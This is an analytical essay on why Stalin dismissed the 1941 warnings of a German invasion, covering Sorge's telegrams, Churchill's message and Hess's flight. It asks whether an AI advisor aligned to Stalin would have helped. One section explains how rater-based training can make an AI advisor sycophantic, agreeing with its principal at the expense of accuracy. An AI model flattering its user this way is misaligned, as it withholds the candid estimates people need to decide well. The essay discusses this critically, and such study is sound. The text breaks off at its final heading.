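# Stalin's dismissal of the warnings before the German invasion of 1941, and whether an AI advisor aligned to him would have helped

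## What Stalin believed in early 1941 and how reports reached him

Germany invaded the Soviet Union early on 22 June 1941, in an operation Hitler had code-named Barbarossa. By then Joseph Stalin, the Soviet dictator, had been reading warnings of the attack for months. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, mentions one count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. Stalin dismissed most of the warnings as disinformation or British provocation. On the first morning of the invasion, German troops captured Soviet soldiers in their barracks.

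Historians have long argued about why Stalin dismissed the warnings of a German invasion. His case is also a good test of whether an AI advisor tuned to suit the leader it worked for would have talked him out of his conviction or reinforced it. The answer depends largely on what he believed, which was less foolish than it seems in hindsight.

### The pact, the directive and the first weeks

On 23 August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union promised not to attack each other for ten years (*The German-Soviet Non-Aggression Treaty*, German History in Documents and Images, 1939). A secret protocol put Finland, Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere of influence and divided Poland along the rivers Narew, Vistula and San. Hitler invaded Poland a week later. Stalin took eastern Poland, then the Baltic states and some Romanian territory, and traded Soviet grain and oil for German machine tools and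 weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the pact expecting Germany to wear itself out in a long war with Britain and France. *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds?* (Hill, 2010) describes how France instead collapsed in June 1940, far sooner than Moscow had expected, making a German attack possible years earlier than it had anticipated.

On 18 December 1940, in *Directive No. 21*, Hitler (1940) ordered his commanders to be ready to crush Soviet Russia in a quick campaign "even before the conclusion of the war against England". They were to finish the longer preparations by 15 May 1941. He had not yet fixed a date for the attack, and he expected to order the concentration of troops perhaps eight weeks before it. He stressed secrecy. Commanders were to word their orders as precautions in case Russia changed its attitude, and to brief as few officers as possible, as late as possible.

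Germany could not hide the troops themselves. The US Army's history of the campaign, in the chapter *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, puts the German force at 148 divisions and just over three million men, three quarters of the German army's field strength, with 3,350 tanks and 2,770 aircraft. Finland and Romania added some 650,000 men. The Soviet Union had about 2.9 million men in its western territory, in 170 divisions, none of them at full strength.

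By the first afternoon the Germans had broken the frontier defences and wrecked much of the Soviet air force on the ground. According to a chronology in The New York Review of Books, the commander of the Soviet Western front had lost radio contact with Moscow by 26 June, and German troops were in Minsk, the Belarusian capital, by 28 June. The next morning Stalin did not appear in the Kremlin. By December the Red Army had lost some 2.3 million men as prisoners or missing, according to figures in the Soviet archives. Hill doubts that a better decision in June would have spared the Soviet Union a terrible summer, but he thinks a defensive deployment, with even part of the border force at proper readiness, would probably have let far more of the men who were lost do some damage before they were overrun.

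### The chain of reasoning

Historians have to reconstruct what Stalin believed from his orders, his scribbled comments and the memories of the men around him. The historian Stephen Kotkin gives the fullest account in Anixneuseis' *When Stalin Faced Hitler*. Stalin's thinking rested mainly on four propositions.

Stalin assumed that Hitler would not fight on two fronts, because Germany had lost the First World War that way. Britain was still undefeated, so he expected Hitler to deal with it first. Germany was also short of raw materials, but it was getting them from the Soviet Union by train and seemed to have no need to invade for them. Soviet military intelligence reinforced this view in June by placing 120 to 122 German divisions opposite the Soviet Union and about as many opposite Britain, when the real number in the east was around 150.

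This was sound strategic reasoning, as Hill says, because a two-front war was folly for a Germany so poorly prepared for a long war. But Stalin was wrong to conclude that Hitler would therefore not start one. Hitler expected a quick victory, so the prospect of a long war on two fronts did not deter him. Kotkin adds that Britain had no army on the Continent in 1941, so there was almost no western front on land. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, whose book *Grand Delusion* is the subject of Haslam's *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941* (2000), found throughout the Soviet documents that Stalin repeatedly deduced what Hitler must do and trusted the deduction more than his agents in the field.

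Britain had badly needed another great power on its side since the fall of France, so it stood to gain from a Soviet-German war. Stalin concluded that warnings of a German attack were plants, mainly British, meant to draw him in. Vyacheslav Molotov, his chief lieutenant, was still defending this "provocation belief" decades later, when he told an interviewer that intelligence agents could push a government into a position it would never get out of. But Britain's motive was weak evidence that the warnings were false, because a British government that wanted the Soviet Union in the war also had good reason to send Moscow a true report, if it had one.

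Soviet planners expected the Red Army to be ready in 1942 at the earliest, and Molotov recalled Stalin naming 1943 as the year it could meet the Germans as equals. The army's own figures support the view that it was not ready. Its mobilisation plan called for 6.5 million men in the west, more than twice the number there in June 1941. Factories had produced fewer than 1,900 T-34s and KVs, the new tanks that outclassed anything the Germans had. By Kotkin's figures, one officer in eight had no military education. Stalin therefore had excellent reasons to want to avoid war in 1941, but the army's weakness was no reason to expect that Germany would not attack. Hill suspects that Stalin's expectation of peace rested partly on his wish for it rather than on evidence.

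Visible mobilisation could itself bring on war, as it had in 1914, when Russia ordered general mobilisation at the end of July and Germany responded with an ultimatum and, on 1 August, a declaration of war. Kotkin writes that Stalin equated general mobilisation with war, and also feared that hawks in the German army might use any incident to push Hitler into attacking. So he prepared secretly, moving divisions west from Siberia and the Far East and calling up some reservists under cover of "large-scale wargames". He would not let the troops take up their firing positions, and Soviet aircraft had to stay six miles back from the border.

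Together, these beliefs meant that the more urgent a warning was, the more it looked to Stalin like bait. He also thought that the obvious response, an alert along the frontier, might start the war. No British agent could have invented the German army itself, but Stalin took its presence as a form of pressure. He expected Hitler to present demands before any attack, which would leave time to bargain (the ultimatum belief), and German deception encouraged him in this. As Hill remarks, the evidence could always be explained away so long as the Germans did not actually attack.

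Historians disagree about how far this reasoning explains Stalin's behaviour. Gorodetsky calls his policy rational and level-headed. Haslam finds that hard to reconcile with Stalin having his own officers and spies shot while Hitler rearmed. Bar-Joseph (2018), in *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, argues that Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, and Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, also wanted to delay the war until 1942 but judged an attack highly likely and asked for measures to meet it. If so, the shared aim of delay cannot explain Stalin's error, and something about how he handled information must. This seems right, though much of what is known about the generals' dissent comes from the generals themselves, and Hill thinks Zhukov quite possibly exaggerated how often he spoke up.

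*The Icebreaker Controversy* (Uldricks, 1999) describes Stalin's policy as appeasing Hitler with oil, raw materials and food until Soviet forces were strong enough. A minority of writers hold instead that Stalin was preparing his own attack and that Hitler struck first. A Soviet officer who defected to Britain made this claim famous in his book *Icebreaker*, written under the pen name Viktor Suvorov, and a General Staff plan of 15 May 1941 for a strike on the German forces massing in Poland gives it some support. Most historians reject the claim because it conflicts with the policy of appeasement, no document shows that Stalin approved the plan, and the army was in no state to carry it out.

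### Five services and one reader

At least five Soviet bodies collected intelligence abroad. Mikhail Meltyukhov (Мельтюхов), in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* ("Stalin's Missed Chance"), lists them:

- the defence commissariat, whose collecting arm was the Intelligence Directorate of the General Staff ("military intelligence" from here on);
- the navy commissariat;
- state security, which in February 1941 became a commissariat of its own, the NKGB;
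- the foreign affairs commissariat, with its embassies;
- the Comintern, the international organisation of communist parties.

Stalin received the reports more or less as they came in and weighed them himself. There was no office above the five organizations to compare their reports, check which sources had been right before, and send him a single estimate that noted the doubts. Meltyukhov blames the services' weak analytical staffs in Moscow for letting so much German disinformation reach the Kremlin.

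The reports would have been hard for anyone to judge. Kotkin notes that almost all of the material was hearsay, with few stolen documents. By 21 June, fourteen of the dates the reports had given for the attack had already passed. Even the best warning of the winter was flawed. Eleven days after Hitler signed the Barbarossa directive, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union. But the attaché's source had not seen the directive, and the report put the war in March. A follow-up in January said the Germans hoped to defeat Britain first. This matched Stalin's own first premise, but the directive provided for attacking the Soviet Union before the war with Britain was over.

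Meltyukhov belongs to the minority who think the Soviets were preparing an offensive, and his reading of the intelligence suits that view. But he makes a fair point that the editors who later published the Soviet reports tended to choose those that events had confirmed, so the published collections look much clearer than the reports did at the time. Steury, who does not argue that an offensive was planned, also thinks Murphy is too ready to count every German troop movement as a warning. Steury still concludes that the intelligence services did their job and that Stalin alone was to blame for ignoring the warnings.

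Stalin had some reason to distrust raw reports from his intelligence services. The summary of Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence* compares 1941 with the American atomic bomb project, where Stalin also held back from accepting his services' findings before reaching a judgement, but judged correctly. However, his only way of telling good reports from bad ones was whether they agreed with him.

Stalin had also weakened his intelligence services by recalling and executing many of his best foreign intelligence officers during the purges of the late 1930s. Haslam says one result was that Moscow had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940. The officers who survived learned that candour was dangerous. Ivan Proskurov, who insisted on telling Stalin the truth, lost his post as head of military intelligence in July 1940, and his successor, Filipp Golikov, admitted long afterwards that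 he had distorted reports out of fear. According to HistoryNet's account of Murphy's book, some intelligence never reached Stalin, and officials altered other reports to fit his conviction that Hitler would finish with Britain first. Some of what Stalin took for independent confirmation was therefore a repetition of his own opinion.

### What "aligned to the leader" could mean

Suppose that in the spring of 1941 Stalin had an AI system that could read everything the five services sent in, and that he asked it whether Germany would attack that summer. Suppose too that its makers had aligned it to him. "Aligned to him" has at least four meanings, and they lead to different answers.

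An AI advisor aligned to Stalin's approval would give the answers he was likely to receive well, which in 1941 meant blaming the warnings on British intrigue. One aligned to his stated beliefs would assume that Hitler would not fight on two fronts and reason carefully from there. It would not need to flatter him, and could correct him on a railway timetable while still telling him that the German build-up was a bluff. In practice, both designs produce a *pleasing advisor*, one whose answers are shaped by the leader's approval, either directly or through his known opinions.

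Stalin wanted to keep his army, his state and his life. An advisor aligned to those interests, by contrast, would have given him the best available estimate, even when it was unwelcome. Such an advisor is a *candid advisor*. It tells its *principal*, the person it works for, what it thinks is true and how sure it is, and leaves him to decide what is good for him and what to do. Candour would not have made Stalin's advisor benign, because it would have been helping a mass murderer.

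The remaining possibility is a system that obeys Stalin's orders, but obedience alone would not always determine whether it was candid. If Stalin had said "give me your honest estimate, whatever I think", an obedient system would have been candid. If he had said "weed out the British provocations", it would have had to judge which reports were provocations without being told whose standard to use. Orders also don't cover what nobody thought to ask. They would not settle, for example, whether the system should volunteer that fourteen wrong invasion dates do not make the fifteenth wrong. Something other than obedience would have to guide the system in these cases, and that would determine whether it was candid or told Stalin what he wanted to hear.

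In present-day AI systems, a good part of that something comes from training on human ratings. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. To turn it into an assistant, they show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices and to score any answer. Then they adjust the language model, over many rounds, so that its answers score higher.

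Suppose the raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, and choose the agreeable one of two equally good answers 55 times in 100. On the usual scale, the second program will give agreement a small bonus of about 0.2 points. Because agreement earns this bonus every time, training pushes the model towards always agreeing, not just 55 per cent of the time. Developers limit this with a penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour. With a penalty weight of 0.1 (an illustrative figure), a model that began by agreeing half the time ends up agreeing about 88 per cent of the time. A weaker penalty brings that figure closer to 100 per cent.

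The result is *sycophancy*, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have measured it in widely used assistants. It can arise without anyone intending it, because raters may sincerely think an answer is correct when it matches what they already believe.

Developers can train against a model's tendency to agree with its raters. For some tasks they can avoid ratings by having a computer check a proof or run code, and reward the model for being right. But they can't check a forecast of invasion until the invasion comes. Had Stalin been the only rater, he would have marked the system's answers in April and May according to what he believed then, and he would not have learned which answers were wrong until Germany invaded on 22 June.

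## Richard Sorge's reports from Tokyo

The most famous warnings Stalin ignored came from Richard Sorge, a Soviet military intelligence officer who lived in Tokyo as a German newspaper correspondent. His telegrams contained mistakes and were vaguer than the popular story, in which he gave Moscow the exact date of the invasion. They would still have given an open-minded reader in June 1941 good reason to worry.

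### A desk at the German embassy

Sorge, the son of a German oil engineer and his Russian wife, spent his first years near Baku and grew up in Berlin. He fought for Germany in the First World War, which left him with a permanent limp. He then took a doctorate at Hamburg and joined the German Communist Party. The Comintern recruited him in 1924. In 1929 Yan Berzin, the head of Soviet military intelligence, hired him and soon sent him to Shanghai.

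In 1933 Berzin moved Sorge to Japan, mainly to find out whether the Japanese meant to attack the Soviet Union. Sorge first went to Berlin, where he joined the Nazi Party and arranged to write for German newspapers. The German police had a file on his communist past, but Berzin gambled that nobody would look at it for a long time.

Sorge's best source on Japan was Hotsumi Ozaki, a journalist and China expert who advised the circle around the prime minister. For news of Germany he depended on the German embassy, and above all on Eugen Ott, the military attaché, who became ambassador in 1938. Sorge understood Japanese politics far better than the diplomats did. After he and Ott toured Manchuria in 1934, Sorge wrote the report that Ott sent to Berlin as his own. Ott knew that Sorge was having an affair with his wife, but tolerated it. By the end of the decade Sorge had a desk at the embassy,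 ate breakfast with the ambassador every day and drafted some of his cables.

Moscow had asked Sorge to build this close relationship with Ott. Kulanov and Sharova (2022), in *Новое в деле Зорге* ("New Findings in the Sorge Case"), quote two letters of 25 July 1936 from Artur Artuzov, the deputy head of military intelligence. Artuzov told Sorge to supply Ott and his colleagues with articles and forecasts, and called the tie with Ott Sorge's most basic task. He wrote that at the hardest moments these German circles would be Sorge's only sources of really important information.

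### How the messages travelled

Sorge's radio operator, a German communist named Max Clausen, enciphered the English-language messages and transmitted them to a station at Vladivostok, code-named "Wiesbaden", which relayed them to Moscow. Staff there deciphered each one, translated it into Russian and passed it to the head of military intelligence, who by 1941 was Golikov. Ryotaro Shimizu, a historian at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, puts the total at more than 600 reports in *北進論とゾルゲ諜報団* ("The Northern Advance and the Sorge Spy Ring").

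Sorge's reports could become distorted on the way to Moscow. Ott's remarks passed through two translations before a Soviet general read them. Clausen had also lost enthusiasm for the work and begun cutting parts of the reports before sending them. Oleson (2024), in *Richard Sorge*, thinks Moscow's doubts may have come partly from these shortened and inaccurate versions.

### The warnings in order

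Sorge warned in 1940 that Germany might soon attack, according to Oleson, but officers in Moscow marked the report "doubtful material". In April 1941 the senior German military attaché in Tokyo disclosed that the invasion plans were complete. He gave no date, but he was right in substance, since Hitler had signed the Barbarossa directive in December 1940.

On 12 May two military envoys arrived from Berlin to brief Ott, and Sorge learned what they said. He told Moscow that Germany had 150 divisions ready and that Berlin expected Leningrad to fall within two months. The number of divisions was almost exactly right, and much closer than military intelligence's own count in June. Leningrad never fell, but Sorge seems to have reported the Germans' mistaken expectation correctly.

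Sorge sent his best telegram on 30 May (31 May in some accounts). It reported that Berlin had told Ott the attack would begin in late June, and that Ott was 95 per cent certain war would come. The forecast was correct. Sorge also passed on Ott's explanation, which is quoted in a London Review of Books review of Owen Matthews's biography *An Impeccable Spy*. According to Ott, the strength of the Red Army forced Germany to keep a large army in eastern Europe and stopped it from widening the war in Africa, so Germany had to remove the threat as soon as possible. This challenged Stalin's main assumption, that Hitler would finish with Britain before turning east. If Ott was right, the unfinished war with Britain was one of Hitler's motives for attacking the Soviet Union.

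On 1 June Sorge reported that he expected war to begin around 15 June. His source was Lieutenant Colonel Erwin Scholl, an old friend who had stopped in Tokyo on his way from Berlin to become military attaché in Thailand. Scholl had served on the same front as Sorge in the First World War and had worked at the Tokyo embassy from 1936 to 1939. He told Sorge that the Soviet forces facing the German left wing were badly placed, which the Germans regarded as a serious tactical error.

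Scholl's date was a week too early. His count of 170 to 180 mechanised divisions close to the border, at least as the *London Review* gives it from Matthews, was worse. Germany did not have that many divisions of any kind in the east, and its 3,350 tanks there would have given each of them only about twenty. But Scholl was right that the attack would come along the whole front.

Military intelligence in Moscow responded to the telegram of 1 June by asking Sorge for more detail and better sources, and on 2 June it told the Soviet military attaché in Tokyo to check the story. These were sensible steps, although it is hard to see how the attaché could have found out what a German officer had told his friends in private. Someone also wrote on the telegram that it belonged on a list of doubtful and misleading reports from Ramsay (Sorge's code name). The *London Review*'s critic attributes a very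 similar note to Stalin. Shimizu, who takes the text from a Russian edition of the telegrams, doesn't name the writer, so Stalin's authorship is uncertain.

Sorge sent his last warning on 20 June. Ott had told him that war between Germany and the Soviet Union was inevitable, and Ozaki had told him that the Japanese General Staff was already discussing what to do when it came. Sorge did not give a day for the attack. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian catalogue of documents from the eve of the invasion, lists the telegram under 20 June and places it in the defence ministry's archive. Ozaki's news was more important than it may have seemed. It did not depend on Ott, because the Japanese government had heard early in June from its own ambassador in Berlin that war was unavoidable.

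### The telegram naming 22 June

The claim that Sorge gave the exact date of the invasion goes back to 1964, when the Soviet government first admitted that he had been its spy. In a passage quoted by Spartacus Educational, Viktor Mayevsky, who wrote the *Pravda* article that made Sorge a hero, claimed that Sorge was at first one day out and later named 22 June. The Soviet press also printed a telegram, supposedly sent on 15 June, which gave 22 June as the start of the war.

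There are good reasons to doubt that Sorge sent the 15 June message naming the day of the invasion. *New Light on Old Spies*, a CIA review of the Soviet publicity from around 1965, concluded that the Soviet authorities wanted a popular hero and had "no desire at this time to publish an accurate history". The historian Gordon Prange found in 1984 that the closest Sorge came to the correct date was 20 June, which he got from Scholl, and that he never claimed to have learned the correct one. Sorge also wrote on 20 June only that war was inevitable, which would be odd if he had named the day five days earlier. Friends saw that the news of the invasion shocked him.

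Prange worked before the Russian archives opened. Shimizu had the telegrams published since then, and the only specific date he reports from them is 15 June. Kulanov and Sharova list the exact date among the questions that newly released files have settled, but they don't give the answer. Some writers go further and call the telegram a Khrushchev-era forgery. The story was probably invented after the war, but this evidence doesn't show whether someone forged a document or journalists embellished the real ones.

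### Why Moscow distrusted him

Sorge's worst problem was that Stalin's police shot the men who had hired and directed him, Artuzov and, in 1938, Berzin. Kulanov and Sharova describe how interrogators tortured Artuzov and other arrested officers, who then named nearly every colleague they knew as an accomplice, including Sorge. This gave Moscow an official reason to suspect him of working for Germany. His friendship with Ott, which Artuzov had ordered him to cultivate, now fitted the accusation. Sorge had also refused to come home in 1937, saying he had too much work. He was probably right to stay away, but his refusal can't have eased Moscow's suspicion.

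Sorge often sent Moscow unwelcome news. In 1938 Genrikh Lyushkov, a senior secret police officer, fled to Japan and described the purges in public, and Sorge passed on his statements without softening them. Shimizu lists this among the likely reasons for Stalin's suspicion of Sorge. During the border war of 1939, Sorge reported that Japan did not want a wider conflict. He was right, but his superiors expected Japan to be preparing an attack. On 1 September they told him that his work was getting slack because he hadn't reported any preparations.

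According to Kulanov and Sharova, Moscow also gave a station abroad more or less money depending on how much headquarters trusted it, and Sorge rarely got what he asked for. Some station chiefs adapted by sending whatever suited Moscow, including things they had made up. Their superiors had in effect trained them to be pleasing advisors, without a dictator having to threaten them personally.

Some of the distrust was reasonable. Sorge drank heavily and had many affairs. In May 1938 he crashed his motorcycle while drunk and carrying notes from Ozaki, and a member of his ring removed them from the hospital just before the police came. British colonial police had identified him as a Soviet agent during his time in Shanghai, and Moscow knew it. An intelligence service had to consider that such a man might have become a double agent. According to Matthews, Golikov still gave this excuse in the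 1960s, when Zhukov asked him why he had hidden Sorge's reports from the General Staff.

Moscow changed Sorge's code name from Ramsay to Inson in May 1941. Kulanov and Sharova show that the change was routine, though historians have sometimes seen it as another sign of distrust. Military intelligence renamed almost all its officers abroad during a reorganisation, and gave everyone in Tokyo a name beginning with the same letter.

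A memorandum explaining the "political distrust" of Sorge survives, but it dates from 11 August 1941, as Shimizu (2021) notes in *ゾルゲ事件と関特演* ("The Sorge Case and the Kwantung Army's Special Manoeuvres"). General Kolganov, who was running military intelligence while Golikov was abroad, wrote it. He argued that Berzin and others might have betrayed the Tokyo group to the Japanese, and added that Sorge was vain. The memorandum is weak evidence of what anyone thought in May, but it shows that Sorge was still distrusted seven weeks after the invasion had proved him right.

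Stalin's verdict on Sorge is known from a spoken remark that others attributed to him. He supposedly complained that Sorge was a bastard who had set up "factories and brothels in Japan" and had even reported 22 June as the date of the attack, and asked whether he was expected to believe him too. Parts of this fit, since Clausen ran a successful business in Tokyo as cover, started with Soviet money, and Sorge's love life was well known. But if Sorge never named 22 June, someone must have changed that part of the remark in retelling it, and may have changed other parts too. The *London Review*'s critic writes that Stalin responded to Sorge's warning by telling Golikov, with an obscenity, to send his "source" to his mother. Those words probably come from a note Stalin wrote on 17 June about a report from Berlin.

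### Did Germany use Sorge to mislead Moscow?

Meltyukhov rejects the idea that Sorge was a priceless source. He points out that even the telegrams that editors selected for publication contain many inaccurate and contradictory statements about German intentions. He argues that Sorge unknowingly became a channel for German disinformation because he got his information at the German embassy.

He is right about the errors and about the risk of the arrangement. Sorge could pass on only what Berlin's officers and diplomats believed or chose to repeat, and he could not check it in Tokyo. There is even some evidence that the Germans doubted him. Oleson writes that they began to suspect him in mid-1940 and told the Japanese military police that he was under surveillance. If they thought he was a Soviet agent, they could have fed him lies.

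But Sorge's main messages contradicted what German deceivers wanted Stalin to believe, which was that Germany would defeat Britain first and would make demands before attacking anyone else. From 30 May, Sorge reported that Germany would attack the Soviet Union in June, with Britain undefeated, and he mentioned no demands. To plant these reports, Berlin would have had to reveal the invasion, the secret it most wanted to keep.

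Meltyukhov's argument is stronger on the details. An exaggerated count of divisions might have frightened Stalin into concessions, and a date that passed quietly would have made the next warning easier to dismiss. But hearsay explains these mistakes at least as well. Given Hitler's orders on secrecy, Scholl, an officer on his way to a post in Bangkok, could easily have had the wrong day. He also believed that Sorge, an old comrade, was a loyal German. The Gestapo's man at the embassy had also investigated Sorge and decided that the allegations against him were groundless.

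### What a fair reader could have concluded

By June 1941 Sorge had a good record, though he had earned it mostly on Japan. In 1936 he had kept Moscow informed about the secret talks that led to the German-Japanese pact against the Comintern, and his chief had recommended him for a medal, which the leadership refused. He had judged correctly that Japan did not want the border clashes of 1938 and 1939 to grow into a general war. This was evidence that he was honest and careful, but it was weaker evidence about Germany, where he had nobody as well placed as Ozaki. (In September 1941 he reported, again correctly, that Japan would not attack that year. Much of his fame rests on this, but nobody could have counted it in his favour in June.)

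Suppose a reader at the end of May put the chance of a German attack that summer at one in four, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose too that Ott was three times as likely to receive such news if an attack was coming as if Berlin was bluffing. This factor of three is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. Multiplying the odds by three makes them even, so the chance of an attack rises to 50 per cent.

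The later telegrams should count for less, because much of what they contained came from the same people in Berlin. With ratios of 1.5 for Scholl's news and 1.3 for the message of 20 June, the chance rises to 60 and then about 66 per cent. Wrongly treating the three telegrams as independent, each with a ratio of three, would give 90 per cent. These numbers are made up for illustration, but I expect a German attack would look like a serious danger under most reasonable choices.

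Stalin believed the warnings were British provocations. If he thought he would receive them just as often whether or not Germany planned to invade, no number of telegrams could change his mind. The belief in a provocation was hard to defend for Sorge's reports, because his information came from a German ambassador and a German officer, and a British plot would have had to use both men.

Sorge's credibility should not have suffered much when 15 June passed without an invasion. On 30 May he had reported that the attack would come in the latter part of June, and ten days of the month remained when he sent his last telegram before the invasion.

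## Churchill's warning and the suspicion of British provocation

Sorge got his news from Germans, so a British plot was an unlikely explanation for it. Stalin had more reason to suspect Winston Churchill, the British prime minister. Churchill had led the call for armed intervention against the Bolsheviks after 1917, and he now needed an ally against Hitler. His warning to Stalin was true, but it was short and hard to interpret. It also reached Moscow late, a few days after the British ambassador had hinted that Britain might make peace with Hitler at Soviet expense.

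### Three tank divisions

At the end of March 1941 Churchill read a report on the movements of five German Panzer (tank) divisions, which had gone through Romania towards Greece and Yugoslavia. When the Yugoslav government agreed to join Germany's alliance, three of the divisions turned north for Cracow in occupied Poland. Then a coup in Belgrade overthrew that government, and the Germans sent the three divisions back to Romania. The manoeuvre took about sixty trains.

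Churchill told the story in *The Grand Alliance*, a volume of his war memoirs that Distributed Proofreaders Canada has put online. He recalled that the report lit up the eastern scene "like a lightning flash". He reasoned that Hitler needed those tanks in the Balkans and would have sent them to Poland only if he meant to invade the Soviet Union in May. He thought the coup had perhaps delayed the invasion until June. His reasoning was good, and he turned out to be right.

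Churchill's telegrams from the time are more cautious than his memoir. On 30 March he wrote to Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, that the reversal meant an attack on Yugoslavia or perhaps Turkey, and that the "Bear will be kept waiting a bit". He also thought it was the clearest sign so far of large German designs towards the east, but he did not write that Hitler would invade the Soviet Union or suggest a month. He may just have been discreet in a telegram, but some of the certainty in the memoir probably came later.

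On 3 April Churchill sent Stafford Cripps, the ambassador in Moscow, a three-sentence message to give to Stalin in person. He wrote that he had "sure information from a trusted agent" that the Germans had begun moving three of their five Panzer divisions from Romania to southern Poland once they thought they had secured Yugoslavia. They had cancelled the move when they heard of the coup there. He ended, "Your Excellency will readily appreciate the significance of these facts."

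The catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1941) gives the source as Enigma decrypts, which were German radio messages whose cipher the British had broken, so there was no agent. Churchill had to hide this, and he was still hiding it when he published the memoir. Stalin therefore could not tell how good the information was. As far as he knew, a government with its own interests at stake was passing on a report from an unnamed spy.

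Churchill hoped that a short and cryptic message would make Stalin ponder, but he did not write that Germany would attack. Read literally, the message said that some tanks had set off towards the Soviet border and then turned back. Stalin had to work out for himself why Hitler would send tanks to Poland when he needed them elsewhere. If Stalin expected Germany to make demands before fighting, he could easily decide that the tanks were meant to frighten him. Eden's own notes for Cripps referred to Hitler's "previous plans for threatening Soviet Government", although they also warned that Hitler meant to attack sooner or later if he could.

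Eden also suggested that the Soviet Union send material help to Turkey and Greece, and through Greece to Yugoslavia. Cripps was not to imply that Britain wanted anything for itself. A follow-up telegram of 5 April, also at the Churchill Archives Centre, proposed that Stalin begin defensive preparations and seek allies. This may have been sound advice for Moscow, but Britain had troops in Greece and badly needed help defending it.

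### Cripps holds the message back

Cripps did not deliver the message. On 11 April he had sent Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign commissar, his own long letter urging the Soviet Union to help open a Balkan front against Germany (Cripps, 1941). The next day he told London that Churchill's note made the same case more briefly and less forcefully. He argued that the Soviet government would not understand why he was formally presenting "so short and fragmentary a commentary" on facts it surely knew already, and that delivering it would be "a serious tactical mistake".

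Eden partly agreed with this, but Churchill did not, and on 16 April and again on 18 April he insisted that the message be delivered. On 19 April Cripps sent the text to Vyshinsky, without comment, and asked him to pass it to Stalin. Vyshinsky later confirmed in writing that he had done so; the telegrams in the memoir give both 22 and 23 April as the date of his confirmation. According to Gorodetsky's *Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion*, Stalin received the message on 21 April. By then Germany had overrun Yugoslavia, so the coup there, which had caused the tanks to be turned back, no longer offered any protection.

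Churchill continued to resent the delay in delivering his warning. He wrote that he could not judge whether prompt delivery would have changed events, but that with direct contact he might have saved Stalin from losing so much of his air force on the ground. Gorodetsky (1986), in *Churchill's Warning to Stalin*, is wary of this account and notes that Churchill printed Cripps's telegram of 12 April "with obvious omissions".

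The sixteen-day delay probably made little difference. Stalin had two months to consider the message after receiving it, and when the British gave his ambassador far more precise information in June, Stalin still did not put the army on a war footing. Cripps was also right that the note was obscure. What he told the Soviet government on his own initiative did more harm than the delay.

### A hint of a separate peace

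Cripps believed that only the Soviet fear of a deal between Britain and Germany would bring Moscow closer to London. The Foreign Office had refused to play on that fear, because doing so might drive Stalin to appease Hitler even more. Cripps played on it anyway, without instructions, in a long memorandum that he handed over a few days before Churchill's message.

He wrote that if the war dragged on, "certain circles in Great Britain" might be tempted to end it on terms then circulating in Germany, under which Western Europe would return to its former status and Germany would be free to expand to the east. He added that Britain did not have the direct interest in keeping the Soviet Union intact that it had in keeping France intact.

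Together, the two documents implied that Germany might be about to attack Stalin and that Britain might let it. Gorodetsky argues that they backfired by strengthening the suspicion that a desperate Britain was trying to drag the Soviet Union into the war. Cripps was trying to frighten Stalin into an alliance, and Churchill's message looked like another attempt to do so.

Britain's hope of a new estrangement between Germany and Russia was public knowledge. According to Time's *Russia Greetings to Joe*, Hitler openly mocked it in the summer of 1940, while Cripps was in Moscow working "like a beaver" to bring it about. ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents* includes a German naval attaché's report of 24 April 1941 that Cripps was predicting war for 22 June. Hitler did not settle on that day until the end of April, so if the report is accurate, Cripps had made a lucky guess. A 1945 biography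 of Stalin on the Marxists Internet Archive, which is not a strong source, says that Cripps gave foreign journalists a date within a week of the right one as early as March. The Kremlin could easily have seen this as a British campaign to divide it from Germany.

### The flight of Rudolf Hess

On 10 May Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi Party, flew to Scotland on a peace mission of his own. The British government had not expected him and said almost nothing about it.

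This alarmed Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London. An essay from the International Churchill Society (2024) describes him as a "double interpreter" who tried to explain Churchill to Stalin and Stalin to Churchill. Maisky hurried to the Foreign Office, where a junior minister would tell him nothing. According to rumours in London, prominent people were negotiating with Hess. Maisky concluded that the cabinet was seriously considering an offer. He cabled Moscow that Churchill, Eden and the Labour ministers had rejected talks at once, but that others, such as Lord Simon, wanted to sound Hitler out. In June he learned that the government had chosen Simon, a well-known appeaser before the war, to question Hess.

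Sorge reported that Hess had come with Hitler's approval, in a last attempt to arrange peace. Hess seems to have acted alone, in which case Sorge was wrong again, but his report gave Stalin what looked like confirmation from a source on the other side of the world.

British officials then deliberately made matters worse by exploiting Hess's flight. On 13 May Cripps suggested using whatever Hess revealed to stiffen the Soviet Union against Germany, perhaps by "increasing their fears of being left alone to face the music". In early June the Foreign Office spread a story through covert channels that the flight showed a growing split in Germany over Hitler's policy of working with the Soviet Union. The story was meant to convince Moscow that Hitler would break any promise he made. Gorodetsky shows that the officials knew they were using Hess dishonestly. Stalin was therefore right that the British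 were planting stories about German intentions.

But Stalin should have drawn a different conclusion from Hess's flight. According to Gorodetsky, Stalin assumed that Hitler would have to sound out London about peace if he meant to turn east before defeating Britain. Nikita Khrushchev, then the party leader in Ukraine, recalled telling Stalin that Hess must be on a secret mission to free Hitler to attack in the east, and said that Stalin agreed. Khrushchev's memories of Stalin call for some caution, but if this one is accurate, Stalin took Hess's flight as the signal he expected before an invasion.

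He seems to have responded by watching London more closely. If Hitler could attack only after a bargain with Britain, British politics would give the best notice of an attack, and Maisky's reports on Simon and the appeasers would matter more than the number of German divisions in Poland. But Hitler needed no such bargain, so the fear of a separate peace misled Stalin as much as the fear of provocation did. The fear of provocation gave him a reason to doubt British warnings, since Britain might well invent them to start a Soviet-German war, whereas a British peace with Hitler would have made an attack more likely.

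### What British intelligence expected

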